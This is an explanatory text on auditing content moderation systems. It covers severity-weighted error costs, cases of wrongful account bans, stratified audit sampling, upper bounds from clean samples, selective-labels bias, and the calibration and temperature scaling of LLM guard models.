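System B makes half as many errors as System A and scores higher on accuracy, precision, recall and F1. But its severity-weighted error is 0.0417 per decision, compared with 0.0050 for A, and almost all of the difference comes from four posts.

The result depends on the cost of a severe miss. If that cost is c, B has the lower total only when

15 + 4c + 2 < 50, so c < 8.25

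Anyone who thinks that missing a credible death threat is at least nine times as bad as missing a mild violation should therefore prefer A, and few people would put the ratio lower. The result also depends on the weight given to a wrongful removal. If that weight is w instead of 2, B is better when c, the weight of a missed death threat, is less than (15 + 9w)/4. If each wrongful removal came with an account ban and had a weight of 20, the break-even value of c would rise to about 49. With c at 100, B would be better only if a wrongful removal were worse than about 43 mild misses.

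Companies sometimes defend their systems with figures that would also favour B, which catches more violations than A and makes fewer mistakes. A Meta spokesman said that the company's new tools find 10% more violations than its human staff do, with 13% fewer errors, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's tools may be better at every level of severity, but these two figures don't show whether they are.

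### Severe false alarms

Like the former teacher whom Instagram banned twice, Lucia, a 21-year-old from Texas, complained of a false accusation involving child abuse. She told the BBC that Instagram had suspended her for just over two weeks under its child sexual exploitation policy. Instagram did not tell her which post led to the suspension, but she suspects it was a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. She hopes to work in juvenile justice, where such an accusation could be especially damaging.

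In February 2021, Google wrongly disabled the account of a Californian called Mark, who had photographed his toddler's genitals for a medical consultation. The police investigated him for nearly ten months and concluded that no crime had occurred, according to The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father*. He lost his emails, contacts, phone plan and pictures of his son's first years. The digital-rights group EFF says that Google employees looked through all his family photos, and that the company refused to restore the account even after he sent it the police's conclusion.

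The next day, a similar case began involving a father in Houston. According to a New York Times report archived by the AI Incident Database, his son's paediatrician had asked for the photos, and his phone automatically backed them up to Google. The police cleared him too. A follow-up quoted in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* says human moderators had looked at the images in both cases and agreed with the algorithm.

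Lucia's photo and the fathers' photos all belong in the level 0 column of the cost matrix. The fathers' cases score 100 each, but Lucia's temporary suspension would score somewhat less than the 20 for a ban.

A moderation system may sometimes label a post correctly but punish the wrong person. Constantin describes how hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted such material, the model labeled the posts correctly, but Meta still punished the victim of a crime. An auditor who relabels only the posts would miss this error, so the audit also has to check who was responsible for them.

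A false alarm can become more severe without any change in the model. Schneider (2025) reports in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that both platforms changed their guidelines in July 2025 so that people could lose their accounts for liking or saving child abuse content. The previous version mentioned only restricted access to certain features. A model that wrongly labels a family photo as child abuse content can now do more harm to the people who liked it, even if its error rate stays the same. An operator therefore has to revise the cost matrix whenever the penalties change.

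Meta distinguishes false alarms by the action they lead to. Its announcement, quoted in San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI*, lists reports to law enforcement and appeals against account bans among its "highest risk and most critical decisions", in which people would keep a key role. But more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals, Constantin reports. *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, also has "due process concerns" about account bans.

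Even a small error rate could affect many people. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) state that Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. If one in a thousand were wrong, that would be over 2,600 mistaken reports in three months.

Flagging less would reduce these errors but let more abuse through, and misses in this area can be just as severe. OECD's *Instagram's AI Fails to Block Child Abuse Ads in India* (2026) summarises a BBC investigation in which Instagram's automated checks passed paid advertisements for child abuse material. Both kinds of error range from minor to disastrous here, so a single rule such as "a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm" can't describe them. The cost matrix can represent this range because it scores each action separately.

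### Are the weights arbitrary?

An obvious objection is that someone has to make up the weights. No measurement shows how many insults equal one death threat, so whoever sets the weights can determine which system scores better. The maker of System B could set the weight of a severe miss at 5 and report a total of 37 against System A's 50.

One way to grade errors is to ask the public how bad they are. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked 160 people to rate a fictional social network's decisions about hateful and harmless tweets. Half could use any number to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a decision, and half used a scale with 100 levels. The first group gave misses an average of −28.1 and false alarms −16.7, making a miss about 1.7 times as bad. The second group's averages were −62.4 and −51.0, a ratio of only 1.2. The paper's discussion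 section states that users minded false alarms more, but this contradicts its results table.

The ratio therefore depends partly on how researchers ask the question, as Americans' ratings of child abuse imagery relative to clickbait did in the survey by Jiang and colleagues. It also gives all hateful tweets the same weight, so it doesn't help decide how much worse it is to miss a severe one than a mild one.

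Which detector ranks best also depends on whether correct decisions earn credit. Lammerts and colleagues used the first group's ratings to compare three hate-speech detectors that could pass doubtful tweets to a person. On familiar data, the best detector was one of the two most accurate when correct decisions earned credit, but the third, with slightly lower accuracy (84.5% against 85.3%), was best when they didn't.

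Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, derived costs from annotators' votes instead. They charge more for an error the more strongly annotators agree on the right label:

cost = |ln((yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1))|

An error on a comment that ten annotators unanimously call toxic carries a penalty of 2.40, compared with 0.34 for a comment that splits them six to four. On a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, a simple classifier got 5.3% of its decisions wrong but received only 1.8% of the maximum possible penalty. Most of its errors were on comments that people also disagreed about.

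That is useful to know, but agreement doesn't measure harm. Ten people will readily agree that a crude insult is toxic but would split over the parking message, so this formula would give little weight to missing the threat. Kang and Mussmann warn that calling ambiguous cases "low-cost" could excuse poor performance on posts affecting marginalised groups, if few annotators come from those groups. They recommend using a diverse pool of annotators and checking whether low agreement clusters around particular groups. Their framework allows other ways to weight errors, so a team could replace the votes with a severity rubric.

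Kang and Mussmann also reply to the objection. They point out that ordinary accuracy uses weights too, since it treats all errors as equal, and argue that rough weights are better as long as they put the errors in the right order. I agree that accuracy uses weights, but the right order is not always enough to choose between systems. If severe misses count as 3, wrongful removals as 2 and mild misses as 1, the order is the same as before, but B now wins with the lower total, 29 to 50.

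How much the weights matter depends on how the systems differ. In Kang and Mussmann's experiments, the weighted error ranked methods almost exactly as the plain error rate did, with rank correlations of about 0.95 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. The methods mostly made similar kinds of errors in different amounts. Training models with the severity weights did not consistently help, so an operator can't rely on that alone to fix severe errors.

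*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) reports a much weaker match. Its benchmark, VoxParity, tests voice agents rather than moderation models, but scores them with a similar cost matrix. Each of the 183 scenarios keeps a caller's words fixed and changes the sound, which usually changes the right action. In one, a caller asks for an inhaler refill while gasping for breath. None of the 28 systems passed the call to a clinician, and 25 processed the refill.

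Mangla multiplies a weight for the stakes by a weight for what the system did.

| Stakes | Weight | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life safety | 10 | Carries out the routine request when the caller needs protection | 1.0 |
| Financial loss or fraud | 5 | Does nothing, or takes the wrong protective step | 0.5 |
| Duty to a vulnerable customer | 4 | Overreacts to an ordinary call | 0.2 |
| Privacy or compliance | 2 | Makes another service error | 0.2 |
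| Service friction | 1 | Asks a clarifying question or hands the call over | 0.1 |

The risk score is 100 times the average of stakes × outcome / 10. On a life-safety call, carrying out the routine request therefore adds ten times as much risk as asking a question.

Risk and accuracy ranked the systems quite differently, with a correlation of 0.48. Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni took exactly the right action only 9% of the time, yet its risk score of 9.0 matched that of Qwen3.8-Omni, one of the most accurate systems. Its risk score was good because it asked for clarification on 73% of the calls that needed protection, and the weights barely penalize that. A moderation system that sent almost everything to human review would look just as safe under such weights, even if the reviewers could never keep up.

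Mangla then tried nine weightings. Replacing the stakes weights with 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 left the ranking unchanged. Counting a clarifying question or handover as half an error, or counting only the unsafe routine actions, changed the order in the middle of the ranking. The weights also affected how many systems were riskier than a baseline that only reads a transcript. The unweighted error rates stayed the same throughout, and human volunteers always carried less risk than the systems. Severity weights may still matter to a moderation team, since Mangla's range only up to ten to one and a team might reasonably use a hundred to one. But the team should give as much thought to the penalties for inaction and human review as to the penalty for a severe miss.

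The choice of weights matters much less if an auditor publishes the number of errors for each true level and action. A reader who gives a severe miss a weight of 20 can work out that B's total is 97 and A's is still 50. Reporting the worst level separately also helps. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for robots with "High-Severity Recall", the share of near misses and collisions that a model predicts, leaving out minor failures. Any weighted total should come with results under several weightings and the break-even point, such as the 8.25 above.

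For the worst errors, an operator can set a hard limit instead of a weight. It might reject any system that misses more than 1% of level 4 posts, then choose the remaining system with the lowest weighted error total. B misses 4 of 100 level 4 posts, so it fails no matter how many mild errors it avoids. A system could meet this limit by flagging everything, so the operator also needs a limit on severe false alarms, such as mistaken police reports. These limits are still value judgments, but they are easier to debate than how many insults count as much as one death threat. However, they are harder to verify. A missed none of the 100 level 4 posts, but a system that misses 2% of such posts would also catch all 100 about 13% of the time.

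## Drawing an audit sample that catches rare, severe errors

The comparison of Systems A and B assumed that someone had already found 100 level 4 posts. Posts that severe are so rare that a *simple random sample*, in which every post has the same chance of selection, would find few of them. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that violent hate speech made up 0.025% of tweets on one day in 2022, averaged across eight languages. At that prevalence, 10,000 random posts would contain about 2.5 cases on average, and roughly one such sample in twelve would contain none.

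An auditor will find even fewer misses than violent posts. If the model lets through a fifth of the violent posts, a sample of 10,000 labeled posts will contain half a miss on average, and about 61% of such samples will contain none. Collecting 100 violent posts would take about 400,000 labels.

### What a clean sample proves

A sample without any severe misses still limits how common they can be. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n random posts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

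(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety, where a side effect that no trial participant had could still affect up to 3 in every n patients.

By this rule, a clean sample of 10,000 posts gives an upper bound of 0.03%. That is higher than the prevalence of violent hate speech in the Twitter data, so the sample couldn't rule out a model that misses every violent post.

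The rule also works within a single severity level. System A caught all 100 level 4 posts, so its true miss rate on such posts could be as high as 3%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) calculate in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 items with no misses, and lowering it to 0.5% takes 598. At a prevalence of 0.025%, an auditor would need about 1.2 million random posts to find 299 violent ones.

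### Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

*Stratified sampling* makes better use of the labels. The auditor divides the posts into groups, called strata, using something already known about every post, and samples each group at its own rate. A natural choice is a risk score from the moderation model or, preferably, from a different model.

Suppose a model lets a million posts through, and 10,000 of them have high risk scores. The auditor labels a random 1,000 of the high-risk posts and a random 1,000 of the rest.

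| Group | Posts | Sampled | Severe misses found | Posts each sampled post stands for | Estimated severe misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Low risk | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 |

The estimate multiplies the misses found in each group by the group's size over its sample size:

estimated total = Σ (Nₕ / nₕ) × kₕ

Here Nₕ is the number of posts in group h, nₕ is the number sampled and kₕ is the number of misses found. To estimate total harm instead, the auditor replaces kₕ with the summed harm of the errors found in that group. A simple random sample of 2,000 posts would have contained 0.4 of these 200 misses on average, compared with 20 for the stratified sample.

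The weights are essential because without them, 20 misses in 2,000 labels would suggest 10,000 in the million posts, fifty times the weighted estimate. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) shows the effect of weighting in a literature review. It checked an automatic screening rule on 120 of the 1,870 papers the rule had included and 120 of the 840 it had excluded. In the raw sample, the rule kept 87.2% of the eligible papers and rejected 70.8% of the ineligible ones. After weighting, those figures became 93.8% and 52.1%.

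The usual confidence interval for a stratified total comes from its variance:

variance = Σ Nₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × pₕ(1 − pₕ) / (nₕ − 1)

where pₕ = kₕ/nₕ. For the high-risk group, this gives a standard error of about 42, so the 95% interval runs from about 118 to 282 misses. The low-risk group adds nothing to the variance, because its pₕ is zero. An auditor who reported "118 to 282" for all million posts would be treating 990,000 of them as free of severe misses on the strength of 1,000 labels.

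By the rule of three, the rate in the low-risk group could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean 2,970 severe misses among the group's 990,000 decisions. The audit has therefore found good evidence of about 200 severe misses but can't rule out nearly 3,000 more. To set one upper limit for both groups together, the auditor can allow each group half of the 5% chance of error. The limits are then about 3,650 for the low-risk group and 310 for the other, or just under 4,000 in total.

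The same problem can affect published intervals. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of the 591 papers that the review had excluded, including at least two from each of 41 categories. Seven were eligible, which gave a weighted error rate of 4.5% and an interval of 0.7% to 8.4%. The sample contained no errors in at least 34 of the categories, so those categories added nothing to the estimated variance and the interval is probably too narrow.

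Reducing the uncertainty about low-risk posts takes many more labels. To show that the group contains fewer than 200 severe misses, the auditor would need to label about 14,800 posts without finding one. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any method that rules out m misses among N unflagged posts needs a number of labels roughly proportional to N/m, even if it chooses each post based on the previous labels. In this example, a method that succeeds at least 95% of the time when there are no misses needs about 4,500 labels on average. The auditor can use fewer only by assuming something about the low-risk posts, such as that the risk score is reliable, but the audit is supposed to test such assumptions.

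Stratifying by action helps an auditor catch severe false alarms. If a platform reported 50 users to the police last month, the auditor can check all 50 cases. Each then has a weight of 1, and there is no sampling error.

### Giving every post its own chance of selection

Auditors don't have to divide posts into a few groups. At the image-sharing platform Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item its own chance of selection:

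sampling weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

They then divide each sampled item's contribution by its selection probability, which undoes the oversampling. The estimated share of views that went to violating items is

Σ (views × violation / probability) / Σ (views / probability)

where violation is 1 for a violating item and 0 otherwise. The risk score only affects which items the system samples and never serves as a label. The small constant ensures that items with very low scores can still be picked. Over a year of daily use in three policy areas, samples that took the score into account contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples based on views alone.

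Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than ignoring it, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as using the plain score. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score has almost no chance of being selected, but if it is, its very large weight distorts the whole estimate.

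Weighting by views would be a poor choice for threats because the parking message would almost never enter the sample. Auditors looking for threats should count posts instead.

### Why appeals and reviewed posts are not enough

Human labels from review queues and appeals can't show how much the model misses, however many there are. Platforms already have large numbers of them, and using them would be much cheaper than labelling thousands of harmless posts, but they cover only flagged posts. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove the limit with two hypothetical platforms that have identical flagged posts and identical reviewer decisions. Every unflagged post is harmless on the first platform and a violation on the second. An auditor who sees only the flagged posts gets the same data from both, so any upper bound that holds for both has to allow for every unflagged post being a violation.

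Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting it when he advised a company on small loans. He could look up whether the borrower repaid if the AI would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but not if the AI would have approved a loan that the officer refused, because that loan was never made. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that doctors have long known a version of the problem as verification bias, which arises when only selected patients get the definitive test for a disease. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the affected fields.

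A platform comparing an old model with a new one faces the same difficulty. If the new model would pass a post that the old one sent to review, the auditor can check the reviewer's verdict. But if the new model would flag a post that the old one passed, usually nobody has judged that post. The platform can have someone label it, whereas a lender can't find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid without making the loan.

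Appeals have a similar gap. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 users appeal, and 40 of them win. The reversal rate is 40%, but the true share of wrongful removals could be from 4%, if all the unappealed removals were right, to 94%, if they were all wrong. People who appeal may be more confident, more fluent in the platform's language or more dependent on their accounts than those who don't.

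User reports can reveal only some misses. Dobi and colleagues point out that users don't always report harmful content, especially if they went looking for it. At Pinterest, the number of confirmed reports tracks the measured prevalence only weakly.

Every audit therefore needs a random sample of the posts that nobody flagged, reported or appealed, including those with the lowest risk scores. New slang or a new kind of threat is likely to score low because it wasn't in the model's training data. A random sample can also keep an audit unbiased when the risk score becomes less accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made the score much less informative in their simulation, the confidence interval widened by 63%, but the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average.

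### How lawyers test their discard pile

Lawyers have faced a similar sampling problem for years. In a large lawsuit, each side may have to find the relevant documents among millions of files. Software ranks the files, people review those near the top, and the rest go into a discard pile. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) argue in *TAR on Social Media* that content moderation is the same kind of task, since both try to find nearly all the items in a category that is usually rare, without reading everything.

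To test the discard pile, lawyers draw a random sample from it and count the relevant documents. The share of the pile that is relevant is called its *elusion*. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. That margin is 80 times the prevalence of violent hate speech. A model that caught none of it would have an elusion of only 0.025% and would appear to be doing very well.

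Recall is more informative, but it requires an estimate of how many violations the system caught. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a filter sends 30,000 to review and discards 70,000. An auditor samples 300 discarded sentences and finds none relevant, so the filter discarded at most 853 relevant sentences. Of 500 sentences sampled from those sent to review, 100 are relevant, so the filter sent at least 4,983 relevant sentences to review. Recall is therefore at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or 85%, with 95% confidence. If one of the 300 discarded sentences had been relevant, this lower bound would have dropped to 79%.

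The same calculation is less reassuring for the million posts. Suppose the platform also correctly removed 800 severe posts over the same period. With 200 severe misses, its recall would be 80%. If the low-risk group contained another 2,970, recall would be about 20%.

### Labelling the sample

The labellers should not know what the system decided, what score it gave or which group a post came from. The auditor can mix the groups and show the posts in random order. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) warn that if assessors know or can guess the earlier decision, there is no limit to how wrong the estimates can be.

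A single expert isn't enough either. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) re-examined a case in which an expert and a team of contract lawyers had judged the same documents. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those the lawyers considered relevant. A system can therefore score well or badly depending on whose judgment the auditor treats as correct.

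Tonneau and colleagues used a more careful design, in which three native speakers independently labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral and the majority label stood. When all three disagreed, they discussed the tweet. The researchers hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and returned the whole batch if an annotator missed one. The lead researcher also rechecked every tweet that at least one annotator had called hateful, though this couldn't catch hateful tweets that all three had missed.

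Labelling mistakes matter most in the low-risk group, where each sampled post represents 990 posts. If a labeller marks one harmless joke in that group as a death threat, the estimate rises from 200 severe misses to 1,190. Several people should therefore check every apparent miss in that group.

Dobi and colleagues describe the general problem with a formula. If labellers catch a share r of true violations and wrongly mark a share f of acceptable items, then

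measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 0.1%, r of 90% and f of 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. An auditor who knows r and f can correct for this:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. By the rule of three, labellers would have to judge about 3,000 acceptable posts without a mistake to confirm that f is below 0.1%. Labellers who overlook violations make severe misses look rarer than they are. The rule of three assumes that labellers recognise every miss in the sample. If they recognise only 80% of severe misses, the limit for the low-risk group rises from 2,970 to about 3,700.

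Language models make large samples much more affordable. Pinterest uses one to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each of three policy areas, at about 5% of the cost of human labels. Before launching a measurement, Dobi and colleagues compare the model's labels with the majority vote of three people, and they keep sending random items to human labellers afterwards. These human checks are important in an audit because a language model may make the same mistakes as the moderation model and also label a missed threat as harmless.

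The auditor should also report results separately for each language and for groups that may suffer more errors. In the Twitter data, agreement between annotators ranged from a kappa of 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish, so the same error estimate would be less trustworthy for Spanish. Splitting the sample also raises the upper limit on the error rate. A clean sample of 3,000 posts gives an overall limit of 0.1%, but if it covers ten languages equally, the limit for each is 1%. For all ten 1% limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, the auditor would need 528 clean labels per language instead of 299. Even 45,000 tweets per language yielded only 84 hateful ones in Indonesian and 314 in French, and far fewer violent ones.

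### Signs of a bad audit

Some problems are visible in the audit report itself, even to a reader who can't see the data:

- It gives the sample size but not the number of severe violations in the sample. In the legal case that Cormack and Grossman re-examined, a random sample of 1,000 documents held only 73 relevant ones, so an estimated recall of 64% had an interval from 52% to 75%.
- It states that the auditor found no severe misses but gives no upper limit.
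- It covers only the model. Grossman and Cormack point out that losses multiply along a chain, so a keyword filter with 70% recall, a model with 80% and reviewers with 75% together find just 42% of the relevant items. A platform whose reviewers wrongly clear a quarter of the threats they see needs an audit that includes the reviewers.
- The operator used the same labels to adjust the threshold and to test the result. If a system fails an audit and the operator fixes it using the misses found, the next audit needs a fresh sample.
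- The auditor kept adding posts until the result looked good, without a stopping rule set in advance.
- The sample leaves out posts that disappeared before the auditor collected it. Tonneau and colleagues worked from a copy of Twitter made about ten minutes after each tweet appeared, so their sample still included tweets that the platform or the user later deleted.

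## Checking and correcting a model's confidence

The labels from an audit sample can also show whether a model's confidence is reliable. If a model assigns 99% confidence to decisions that are right only 70% of the time, a platform that uses confidence thresholds will automate many decisions that a person should have made.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. For a yes-or-no decision with a cut-off of 0.5, confidence is the score or 1 minus the score, whichever is larger. The model therefore has 97% confidence that a post scoring 0.97 violates the policy, and the same confidence that a post scoring 0.03 doesn't.

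### Measuring calibration

To check calibration, an auditor groups decisions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were correct. The 1,000 decisions below are invented.

| Confidence | Decisions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
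| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.75 | | 0.100 |

A *reliability diagram* plots the share of correct predictions against average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All five points here would fall below it, which means the model is overconfident.

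*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in group b and N is the total. In the table, ECE is 0.10, or 10%.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help reviewers find its mistakes. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time and gives every decision 75% confidence has an ECE of zero. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy within each group.

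### How well calibrated guard models are

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. They converted each model's raw outputs for the words "safe" and "unsafe" into probabilities. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for judging responses (MD-Judge), and they consider anything above 10% poor. On one set of prompts, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard made most of their decisions with over 90% confidence.

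Calibration was worse on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training. ECE on jailbreak prompts ranged from 35% to 69% across the six guards that judge prompts. ECE on responses to the same prompts ranged from 12% to 31% across all nine guards.

Many of the errors were misses. On the WildGuardMix test prompts, LlamaGuard3 missed 34.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 4.4% of the others. Its ratings of responses also depended partly on the prompts before them. When Liu and colleagues replaced responses with a single blank space, which can't harm anyone, it gave an average probability of "safe" of 63% after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones.

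Newer guards can be less well calibrated than older ones. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured average ECEs of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3, 12.7% for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 13.8% for the largest Qwen3Guard. Their own guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, had an average ECE of 8.8%.

### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence without retraining the model. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found it the simplest of the methods it compared and often the most effective. It works as follows:

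1. Collect labelled items that the model did not see in training, and set some aside for testing.
2. Convert each score into log-odds: d = ln(score / (1 − score)).
3. Divide the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, and convert back: new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)).
4. Choose the T that gives the lowest *log loss*, which is the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label).
5. Measure ECE again on the items set aside.

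A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, 0.90 becomes 0.68, and the parking message's 0.62 becomes 0.54. A score of 0.10 becomes 0.32.

None of these scores crosses 0.5, and their order stays the same, because dividing by a positive number can't change the sign or the order of the log-odds. The model therefore makes the same decisions as before, and a platform that reviews the least confident tenth of them will pick the same posts. Other cut-offs have to move with the scores. If a platform automatically flags posts above 0.80, the equivalent cut-off after scaling is 0.61. If it keeps the old one, a post that used to score 0.90 will no longer be flagged. (With three or more labels, the top label still stays the same, but items can change places in the order of confidence.)

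*Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log-odds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case where that constant is zero. The constant can move scores across 0.5, so it can correct a model that is biased towards one answer, but it also changes decisions.

The labelled items should come from the traffic that the model will judge. Liu and colleagues first chose temperatures on XSTest, a small set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming words. On WildGuardMix prompts, this barely changed LlamaGuard3's ECE, from 20.5% to 20.4%. Choosing the temperature on just 100 items from WildGuardMix's training data lowered ECE to 16.4%. For responses, the XSTest temperature raised ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

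An operator without labels can try *contextual calibration*, which feeds the model a blank input to see which answer it favors and then adjusts for that bias. It slightly improved average calibration on prompts for five of the six guards, but it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 14.4% to 24.1%. Without labels, the operator couldn't tell whether the adjustment had made calibration better or worse.

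Temperature scaling also needs scores that vary. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that a single temperature cut one guard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. Another guard, which wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. When the researchers limited false positives to 1% of harmless items, that guard kept about a tenth of its recall because so few scores lay between the extremes.

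### Safety-Flag

Error rate, calibration and the ability to pick out mistakes are separate properties, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. *Safety-Flag* measures all three on the same items. Yibo Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign. The benchmarks cover harmful chatbot responses, jailbreaks, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, immoral acts, offensive dialogue and subtle hostility towards groups. Two newer language models relabelled 150 of the items and agreed closely with the benchmark labels (kappas of 0.89 and 0.87).

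The table shows percentage results for the six general-purpose models. The last column is the error rate on the remaining automated decisions if people review the half in which the model is least confident.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 3.8 | 13.6 | 4.4 |
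| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2 | 7.5 | 16.9 | 3.7 | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1 | 26.1 | 19.4 | 5.1 | 20.5 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3 | 10.2 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8 | 54.1 | 12.5 | 4.8 | 32.2 | 24.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8 | 7.7 | 36.8 | 11.8 | 46.4 | 33.2 |

Llama flagged 85% of benign items, and OLMo missed 54% of harmful ones. All six models were overconfident, with best temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Temperature scaling cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the other columns unchanged. ECE is a poor way to choose a model, since OLMo tied for the lowest ECE before scaling but had by far the most misses.

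*Safety-Flag* also tested four dedicated guard models, but not on the benchmark on immoral acts, which falls outside their purpose. They raised fewer false alarms than the general models did on average, but two missed far more harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5%, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

To compare models for a particular platform, Hu combines both error rates into an expected cost:

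R = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is prevalence and λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. At a prevalence of 5% with equal weights, R is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, so OLMo is better even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen is better, with an R of 0.22 compared with 0.36 for OLMo.

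The ratio at which the two models tie depends heavily on prevalence. Qwen becomes the better choice when a miss counts as worse than 3.7 false alarms at 5% prevalence, 19 at 1%, and about 775 at the 0.025% that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for violent hate speech. A platform looking for rare threats could therefore weight a miss at a hundred times a false alarm and still choose a model that misses half the threats. The hard limit on severe misses described earlier would prevent this.

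The benchmark is limited to English items and yes-or-no decisions, and the general models in the table are small and old by current standards. The results also depend on the prompt. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" in 12 tests, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four. Better moderators are available; *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports that the best of 33 systems detect 93% to 96% of harmful content, though it left out borderline cases and did not measure calibration.

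### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of items left to the model alone, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those items. In the table above, Gemma's selective risk falls from 17.3% at full coverage to 8.4% at 50% coverage. The half sent to reviewers contains about three quarters of Gemma's errors, compared with about half if the items were chosen at random. For OLMo, the reviewed half contains about 62% of the errors.

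Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Safety-Flag*, the models' own ratings from 1 to 10 were better calibrated than their token probabilities but worse at separating correct decisions from errors. Such ratings are still useful when a provider hides the probabilities, as with GPT-5.4 mini.

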